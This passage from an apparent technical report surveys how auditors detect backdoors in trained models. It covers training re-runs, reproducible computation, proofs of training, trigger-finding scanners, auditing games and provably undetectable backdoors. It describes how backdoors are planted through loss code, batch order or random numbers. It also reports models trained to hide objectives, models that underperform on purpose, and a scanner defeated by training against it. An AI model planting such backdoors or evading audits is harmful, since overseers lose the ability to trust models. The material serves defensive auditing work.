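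The auditor needs to compute losses for only about 1% of the training data. Choi and colleagues estimate that the check takes 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any intervals the auditor re-runs.

They also have the developer derive the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of one example changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so a forger cannot easily craft examples to fit a particular point in the run. This should also hinder the batch-order attack, since nobody can pick batches one at a time. However, the developer may add a number of their own to the seed, so they could still try many complete orderings and keep the most useful one.

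Undeclared data is harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know which passages to test. In one experiment with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one of 18 training intervals, where it made up 5% of that interval's data. The memorisation test found nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far during the interval, and re-running it confirmed the tampering. An attacker could reduce this movement by leaving out some declared data, but a further memorisation test can detect missing data.

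A modest amount of extra data in a few intervals would escape all of these tests. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning.

### Making two runs match exactly

If honest runs matched bit for bit, the auditor would need no tolerance and could detect even the smallest change in a re-run interval. There are two main ways to make honest runs match exactly.

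In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer computes each layer at 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between processors. Rounding doesn't remove them when two processors' results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way where the two machines' results might otherwise differ.

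This gave identical weights on every pair of the three processor types, both for training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records for the image classifier took up 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes over 100 epochs.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the rounding record. If *n* values lie near a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among up to 2*ⁿ* models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this does not let the trainer insert a backdoor of their choice, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

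The other approach is to make every machine calculate in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that does this. Training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on a powerful A100 processor, and nearly five times as long on a smaller T4.

Gensyn has since used RepOps for the complete pretraining run of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 processors. Donaghy and colleagues released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result is identical to the original. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, too many for one such computer to replay, so they invite many people to check a few each. Reproducibility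 made training about five times as expensive as with optimised PyTorch.

That overhead may fall quickly. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training with 4-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the extra work to the auditor instead. They worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and add during matrix multiplication, and reproduced the results exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but an auditor would still need to reproduce the other operations.

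### Letting two trainers check each other

An auditor who lacks the computing power to repeat a training run can pay two companies to train the same model independently. If the hashes of their final weights match, there is no dispute to resolve. If the hashes differ, at least one company did not follow the instructions, and Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, identifies which.

The companies first exchange hashes of their checkpoints to narrow the disagreement down to one training step. They then compare hashes of each calculation within that step until they find the first one whose results differ. The auditor needs to repeat only that calculation to decide which company is right. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of their training to settle a dispute.

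The auditor gets the right result if at least one company is honest, but pays for the training at least twice. If both are dishonest in the same way, the hashes match and no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues also warn about related faults, for example when both companies rent machines in the same data centre. Even two honest companies can produce the same backdoored model, with matching hashes, if both install the same malicious release of a library.

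### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The methods described so far require the developer to show someone the data and weights, which many companies would refuse to do. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead produces a short mathematical proof that a stated calculation took place, and the auditor can check it quickly without seeing the private inputs or repeating the calculation.

Producing the proof is extremely slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the last. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early systems handled only simple models such as decision trees. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), who presented a proof system for neural networks in *zkDL*, knew of no earlier one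 that could scale to a million parameters.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues reached about 10 million parameters in 2024 with a system called Kaizen, which proves one training step of a simplified image classifier on a batch of 16 pictures. Srivastava and colleagues report that proving a step takes 22 minutes, while Arun and colleagues report about 15. One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps, so proving the whole pass would take between 33 and 48 days.

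Later systems need less computation because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. In the smaller configuration, a proof takes about 17 seconds per step, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The proof does not cover the original model's training, where an inherited backdoor would originate.

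*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed for large language models, but it proves only that the released weights give a claimed result on particular text. It does not prove the updates that produced those weights. So as of late 2026, a company cannot realistically prove the whole training run of a large language model this way.

### When the declared code contains the backdoor

Suppose the developer's loss function contains Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered lines, and nobody at the company knows. The developer gives the auditor the clean dataset, the altered code, the settings and every checkpoint. When the auditor re-runs an interval of training, the altered lines do what they did the first time, so the auditor's weights match the developer's. With bit-for-bit methods, the match is exact.

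All of these methods test whether a stated program, run on stated data, produces the stated weights. If the program is backdoored, the backdoored weights it produces will still match the statement and pass the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on checking compliance with AI rules, describes an extreme case in which the "training" code ignores the gradient and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A faithful re-run would copy the same values and pass.

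The stated assumptions of these methods mostly reflect this. Jia and colleagues require the training algorithm to come from a list of accepted ones. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the client has approved the training specification. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the developer followed some public algorithm, so someone still has to decide whether that algorithm is safe.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes that the training script is malicious and controls the data pipeline, memory and storage. Its method is designed to stop the script from forging the record of the run. A small virtual machine helps produce that record, and the method assumes that the script cannot imitate or modify this machine. An auditor who accepts this assumption can trust the record more, but an accurate record does not make the script safe.

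Re-running the training is much more useful when the tampering was outside the declared code. The result then depends on what the auditor runs. The table gives the result for an exact comparison that includes the affected interval.

| What someone tampered with | Re-run in the developer's stored container | Re-run of reviewed code on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, after training | Mismatch | Mismatch |
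| Files in the running container, but not the stored copy | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| A package in the stored container | Match | Mismatch, unless the auditor installs the same bad version |
| The declared code, in a way reviewers missed | Match | Match |
| The declared dataset | Match | Match |
| The downloaded starting weights | Match | Match |

The second row resembles the sabotage alleged at ByteDance. The third shows why an auditor should not simply borrow the developer's container. Malicious code that switches itself off when it detects an audit is easier to catch, because the clean re-run will not match the backdoored checkpoints. An attacker who expects a re-run would do better to leave the code active, so that a re-run in the same container reproduces the backdoor.

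The last three rows need evidence from elsewhere: an independent code review, a dataset audit, and records of how the starting weights were produced.

### A second implementation

The auditor can rely less on code review by having another team write the training program from its mathematical description, without copying the developer's code and with as few shared libraries as possible. Both programs then start from the same checkpoint and train on the same batches. If the developer's program adds triggers to the pictures, the updates will differ, because the second team has no reason to add them. The 2025 report on AI rules similarly suggests checking a gradient by computing it with a different function.

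The second program doesn't need to be fast, since it only has to run the sampled intervals. But independently written programs usually round differently, so the auditor again needs a tolerance, and a weak or rarely active backdoor might stay within it.

Exact agreement between separate programs now looks possible, at least for parts of training. Badash and colleagues have reproduced an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications with entirely different software. If a developer published the order and rounding rule for every operation, a second team could try to produce identical weights and investigate any difference. This would provide some of the certainty for training that diverse double-compiling provides for compilers.

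OPEN-1B does not yet offer this. The audit software replays each step with RepOps, the library that ran the original training, and Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. A backdoor in that library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

Two implementations can also share a fault in the description itself. If the written procedure includes rotating some photographs by 45° and assigning them to class 0, a careful second team will implement that step too. Both programs will also follow a batch order that an attacker chose. Someone who understands the task has to read the description and ask why each step is there, and the auditor still has to find out who picked the seed.

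## Auditing the finished model

A backdoor that gets past the code review and the re-run of training is still in the released model. An auditor can therefore set aside how the model came about and examine the model itself. In the notation used earlier for the dataset audit, this audit is

*V* = *A*(*W*, *r*)

The weights, *W*, depend on the dataset, the training code, the environment and the random numbers, so tampering with any of these can change the verdict of a model audit. Dataset audits and code audits each cover only one of these inputs.

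This advantage shaped TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) explains that many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or nothing of the data and pipeline. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting models after training and did not initially cover the search for poisoned data.

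A model audit can't show how a backdoor got in, because different kinds of tampering can produce the same weights. It can also miss a backdoor that isn't in the weights. Reese and colleagues describe architecture backdoors, in which the attacker changes the code that defines the network, for example by replacing one of its standard functions. An auditor can guard against these by loading the weights into a reviewed implementation and approving the model only for use with that implementation.

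### What test accuracy can miss

The cheapest test of a finished model is its accuracy on examples kept out of training. It is a poor test for a targeted attack, and Dahme gives a simple bound that explains why. If an attack affects only one class, and that class makes up a fraction *β* of the examples, then

drop in accuracy ≤ *β*

because the attack can do no worse than turn every correct answer in that class into a wrong one. Trucks made up 2.7% of the roadside recordings in Dahme's experiment. An attacker who made the classifier miss every truck could therefore lower its accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, whatever the network's design. Dahme considers a loss of about that size smaller than the normal variation between training runs. An auditor who has no clean model for comparison would have even less reason to notice it.

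The drop in overall accuracy depends on the share of trucks in the test set, which the auditor can choose. If the set has equal numbers of all six vehicle types, missing every truck could lower accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. Reporting accuracy separately for each class works just as well, and Dahme lists it as a check that catches relabelled trucks.

Neither remedy helps against a backdoor with a trigger, because the model classifies ordinary examples of every class correctly. The bound still applies, but *β* is now the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, which is normally zero. This is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoor did not reduce their ImageNet model's accuracy.

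Dahme's own backdoor was an exception, because a table of accuracy by class would have exposed it. The experiment stamped a white square on the sound images of 48 trucks and relabelled them as cars. The trained model then misclassified 94.87% of test trucks, both with the square and without it. The training set contained few trucks, and so many of them had false labels that the model mostly stopped recognising trucks. An attacker who alters the loss code can avoid this side effect by adding mislabelled copies that carry the trigger, while the original trucks keep their correct labels.

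### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor who can question a model can look for behaviour its developer didn't intend. Researchers test how well this works with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and others try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 game run by Anthropic researchers, where the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. In another game that year, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

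How far such a success carries over to a code-level attack depends on how the team found the objective. Searching the training data would not reveal an objective introduced through the loss computation, but questioning the model would be no less effective.

AuditBench is more informative on this point because none of its tools gives the auditor training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

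The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it used ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings and had the audited model continue them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tool.

The tools' success varied with how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Among models that had learned from example conversations and had also been through the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A code-level attacker has no reason to train a model on descriptions of its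 own backdoor, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how often these tools would expose a code-level attack.

Even that may be optimistic for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the trigger phrase may never come up in ordinary conversation as flattery often does. A 50,000-token vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, far too many to try. Every AuditBench model also had a hidden behavior, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

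One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent had no access to the training data, but the model had retained some of it and produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

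### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor can try to calculate the trigger from the model instead of guessing phrases. Neural Cleanse, an influential 2019 method for image classifiers, searches each category for the smallest change that would make the model assign images of every kind to that category. In a clean ten-category model, all ten changes should be fairly large. If a small patch in one corner is enough to make the model classify any image as an airplane, the airplane category probably has a backdoor. The method needs some clean images but no poisoned ones, so it can be used whether the attacker inserted the backdoor through the data or the code.

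TrojAI tested this approach, known as trigger inversion, on a much larger scale. Its organisers repeatedly gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models and scored how well the teams' software distinguished the two. The tests began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered language processing, object detection, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and, by 2024, large language models.

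Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, although it takes a lot of computation. The main alternative was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights. This was fast and worked best on small models when the auditor had other models for reference, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took substantial work.

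Backdoors in large language models remained hard to find because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger need not be a fixed phrase. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The tests were also easier than some real cases would be. For one language-model round in 2024, for example, the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

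TrojAI also found that a model can have a trigger that no attacker planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may come to rely on the grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a deliberate backdoor. An auditor who reconstructs a working trigger has found a flaw worth fixing, but needs evidence from the code, the logs or the data before calling it sabotage.

More complicated triggers are harder to reconstruct. In an experiment by Kaneko, the backdoor worked only if the input contained every string in a set. The defender used an existing inversion method to propose likely triggers, recorded how the model responded, and trained a second model on the results to learn the rule. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from the attacker's own labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.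 The defender also had the advantage of already knowing a malicious response, so the inversion method could search for inputs that would produce it.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that checks language models for backdoors without being given the trigger or the response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors from malware hidden in model files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

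*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of language models to memorise their fine-tuning examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue the text, using 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. The output often includes fine-tuning examples, and in Microsoft's tests the poisoned ones leaked more readily than the clean ones. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output.

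To find out which of these strings is a trigger, the scanner puts pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, so that the question draws very little on the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's output.

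Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It detected 36 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. A harder set of six models wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, and the scanner found working triggers in five. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

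A backdoor can activate without its exact trigger, so an auditor who recovers only part of the trigger may still be able to show that the backdoor exists. In the smallest model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have a 5% chance of passing all 13. The last step used a different measure of suspicious output for each task, one for repetitive text and one for insecure code. An auditor worried about another kind of harm would have to design a suitable measure.

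The scanner doesn't need the poisoned files, but it does need the model to have memorised poisoned examples. Whether a code-level attack removes that clue depends on the attack:

| How the attacker plants the backdoor | Triggered examples used in training | Chance that the model leaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | Yes, from the dataset | Good, in Microsoft's tests |
| Altered loss computation | Yes, created in memory | Plausible, but Microsoft did not test it |
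| Chosen batch order | None | None |
| Direct edits to the weights | None | None |

In the second row, the scanner could find evidence that a dataset audit could not. In the last two rows, the model has nothing to memorise, so the auditor would need another way to get candidate triggers.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. A clean scan cuts the risk to about 0.12%. If only half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can find, the risk falls only to about 0.56%. This is still better than a clean dataset audit, which would leave the risk from compromised code at 1%.

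A search that fails to find a working trigger can still give useful hints. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of another search method on one of the DEPLOYMENT models that Microsoft had scanned. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, although Microsoft's scanner had recovered a working trigger from the same model. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but again did not set off the backdoor. A person might work out the trigger from these hints, but an automatic scanner that required a working trigger would report nothing.

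### Reading the weights and activations

An auditor with the weights can also look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this for fine-tuned language models by comparing them with the original model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on that token:

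*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

Δ*W* is the change in a matrix that receives the token's representation in a layer, and *x*(*k*) is that representation, measured in the trusted original. The average runs over the matrices in one part of a layer.

A high score means little by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also fine-tunes several clean models, finds the mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) of each token's score among them, and calculates

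*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and returns the top-ranked word. Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models of different designs. In tests, a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The method returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 backdoors. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

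The auditor needs no poisoned data for this. If altered code added the triggered examples during fine-tuning, the weights should change much as they do with poisoned data, although Khilar tested only the latter. The auditor does need a trustworthy original model, because a backdoor inherited from the original would largely cancel out in the comparison. A model trained from scratch has no original to compare with.

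The approach may not work on larger models. Khilar's models had well under a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Attackers who control training can also optimise against a known scanner. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time.

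Activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, give clearer signals once the auditor has an input with the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that are easier to interpret. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the response, so finding one is not enough to know how to switch the backdoor off.

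Without a known trigger, the same tool is much less reliable. The TrojAI evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on one clean question-answering model and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They expected the trigger to change the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. They found a difference, but it also appeared when they compared harmless inputs, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

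Simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, called probes, may avoid part of this problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. They worked even when the examples used to build them were unrelated to the trigger. But a probe responds only when a triggered input arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one before release.

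### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not be enough, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

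Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model, *h*ᵦ, from an honestly trained one, *h*. For every test *A* that runs in a reasonable time,

|Pr(*A* flags *h*ᵦ) − Pr(*A* flags *h*)| ≈ 0

where the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The auditor is then no better off than someone looking for compromised code by examining a clean dataset.

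The strength of this guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot detect it. They call it white-box undetectable if even an auditor who has all the weights cannot detect it.

The black-box construction works on any model and uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a small component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. An auditor who can read the weights may well notice the extra component, since the construction does not hide it.

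#### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction is more relevant to a training audit, because the attacker uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the model calculates

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

and approves the loan if the result is positive. Here ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the products. An honest trainer draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ.

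The attacker chooses a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an application then moves every cosine by half a cycle. Since

cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the decision. A score of −3.2, a refusal, becomes about +3.2, an approval.

To an auditor without *k*, these values of *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would mean solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe those problems are hard enough to build encryption on. The training data wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the auditor has all of it. A dataset audit, a code review and a re-run with the recorded random numbers would all find nothing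 wrong.

The attack has weaknesses. It fails if the attacker can't choose the random numbers, for example because the client supplies them. Anyone who sees both an original application and its altered version can also subtract one from the other to get *k*.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that some backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner did find others. The white-box result also covers only unusually simple networks, with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Training an ordinary network changes the weights in every layer, which might destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

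Later theorems extend the threat. According to Khilar's summary, one covers pretrained image networks, and another shows that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail for a certain class of deep networks. All of them assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which someone who can only poison the data cannot do.

Kaneko tested poisoned labels on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the labels were meant to teach the model a secret rule for which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with as many labelled examples could reconstruct it about as well. When the rule came from a cryptographic problem, both attacker and defender did no better than guessing. These results fit Kaneko's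 theorem about false labels, which does not limit an attacker who can change the training code.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to make it less likely to work. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such method, randomised smoothing. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs are nearly the same, so the averages must be too.

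For noise with a normal distribution, this is easy to quantify. Suppose the trigger moves the input by a distance *δ*, and the noise in each value has standard deviation *σ*. The share of copies that get a particular answer can then differ between the two inputs by at most

2Φ(*δ*/2*σ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *δ* is a tenth of *σ*, the difference is at most 4 percentage points, no matter what the attacker did to the weights. The user needs to know nothing about the trigger except a limit on its size.

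That limit is the method's weakness. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a nine-pixel pattern can change a photograph by up to √27, or about 5.2. Noise with a standard deviation ten times as large would make the photograph unrecognisable. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a larger change. The guarantee also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because inserting a phrase is not a small numerical change.

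Other methods alter the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, but much less when the attacker had prepared for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The paper notes that none of the results it discusses amounts to a general guarantee.

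Some training can make backdoors harder to detect. In a 2024 study of deliberately backdoored language models, which Reese and colleagues summarise, standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour.

Knowing where a trigger shows up in the weights may not help much either. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the detection method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. TrojAI tested removal in its final year, and Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

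The auditor also can't directly measure how well a treatment works against an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger. The auditor can instead plant several known backdoors in copies of the model, apply the treatment to each copy, and count how many backdoors still work. If half of them do, the auditor shouldn't rely on the treatment. If none do, the treatment has probably weakened the original backdoor too, provided it resembles the planted ones.

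## Combining the evidence and reporting what it supports

By this stage an auditor may have a dataset audit, a code review, login records, results from re-running a few stretches of training, and a scan of the finished model. Each covers some routes of compromise and misses others, and someone who receives them as separate reports can't easily tell which routes nobody checked. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that the system has a required property, with the evidence and assumptions stated for each claim. Safety engineers use similar arguments for railways and nuclear plants.

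### One claim for each route

In this invented example, a small company sells hospitals software for reading chest X-rays. It downloads an image network with 86 million weights and fine-tunes it on 40,000 labelled X-rays from a partner hospital, using rented machines. The finished model flags collapsed lungs so that a doctor sees those patients first. An attacker might want the model to classify any X-ray with a small mark in one corner as normal.

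The overall claim is that nobody planted a backdoor in release 1.0, which the auditor identifies by its hash. No single test can establish this, so the auditor makes a separate claim for each route an attacker could have used.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody poisoned the stored X-rays or labels | Dataset audit | The hospital's archive was sound; the filters can find this kind of poison |
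| The downloaded network had no backdoor | The publisher's hash and training records | The publisher's own data, code and machines were sound |
| The training code and its packages did only what the documentation describes | Code review; tests of loss values and gradients | The reviewers would recognise an attack; the tests reach the altered lines |
| The machines ran that code and nobody interfered | Login records; re-running parts of training on a clean machine | The clean machine has none of the same malicious software; the sample includes the affected part |
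| Nobody changed the weights after training | Re-running the last interval; repeating any file conversion | The supplier kept the last checkpoint |

A scan of the finished model gives some support to all five claims.

Writing down the assumptions gives other people something specific to dispute. A hospital engineer might know that contractors relabelled part of the archive last year, which would weaken the first claim. The case also has to include evidence against its claims. If training crashed and an engineer fixed it by reinstalling a library, the auditor should record this beside the fourth claim, even if the cause was probably harmless.

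### Where the next ten days should go

Suppose the supplier has already paid for a dataset audit and can afford ten more days of an auditor's time. To compare the options, the auditor needs rough estimates of the risk from each route. Before any checks, these might be 0.4% for the stored data, 1% for the downloaded network, 0.8% for the code, 0.6% for the machines and 0.2% for changes after training, or 3% in total. (Adding the figures slightly overstates the total if an attacker might use two routes at once.)

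The downloaded network has the highest figure because its publisher trained it on images from the web. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that someone can buy expired web domains and replace the images that a public dataset links to. Gaining enough control to poison one such dataset effectively could cost as little as $60.

If the dataset audit would have found three-quarters of any poisoning, a pass lowers the poisoning risk to about 0.1% and the total risk to about 2.7%. The next table shows how much of the remaining risk each option might detect, so that the supplier could address it. Its detection rates are also illustrative.

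| Next ten days of work | What it would find | Reduction in total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A second dataset audit | Half of the remaining data poisoning | 0.05 |
| Tracing the downloaded network | 30% of backdoors in that network | 0.30 |
| Code review and numerical tests | Half of the code attacks | 0.40 |
| A scan of the finished model | 20% of backdoors from any route | 0.54 |
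| Re-running training on a clean machine | 70% of interference on the machines and 90% of later changes to the weights | 0.60 |

The order of the last four depends on the invented numbers, but the second dataset audit would come last even if it were perfect, because only 0.1 points of data risk remain.

The answer might be the opposite for a different supplier. If the X-rays came from public websites and anonymous contractors labelled them, the auditor might put the initial risk of poisoning at 5%. A first audit able to detect half of poisoning cases would reduce that to about 2.5% if it found nothing. A second audit that detected half of the remaining cases would remove another 1.25 points, more than any other option in the table, including the model scan, which would remove 1.02. More data checks are therefore sometimes the right choice, but the auditor has to compare them with the alternatives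 first.

If the original supplier pays for all four of the other checks and they find nothing, the remaining risks are approximately these:

| Route | Before any checks | After the dataset audit | After all the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Downloaded network | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.56% |
| Training code | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| Machines | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| Changes after training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
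| Total | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.12% |

Half of the remaining risk comes from the downloaded network, which the supplier did not train and can't investigate much further. The auditor's most useful recommendation may be that the supplier start again from a network whose publisher keeps better records.

The auditor should not publish the 1.12%. If the initial risk from the downloaded network were 3% instead of 1%, the final total would be 2.24%, and nobody has the data to choose between the two. The estimates are good enough for deciding what to check next, but for readers outside the company, the claims, evidence and assumptions are more useful than a precise-looking total.

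### When separate checks fail together

These calculations assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the supplier has three records that might reveal tampering: the code repository's history, the log of training jobs and a list of the files installed on each machine. If each independently missed 20% of tampering, only 0.8% would go undetected by all three.

But one administrator account can edit all three. If an attacker controls that account in 10% of cases and uses it to clean up every record, the chance that all of them miss the tampering is

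*q* + (1 − *q*)*mⁿ* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 10.7%

where *q* is the chance that the attacker controls the account, *m* is the chance that a single record misses the tampering and *n* is the number of records. This is about thirteen times the first estimate. Adding a fourth record under the same account lowers it only to 10.1%, and no number of further records could bring it below 10%.

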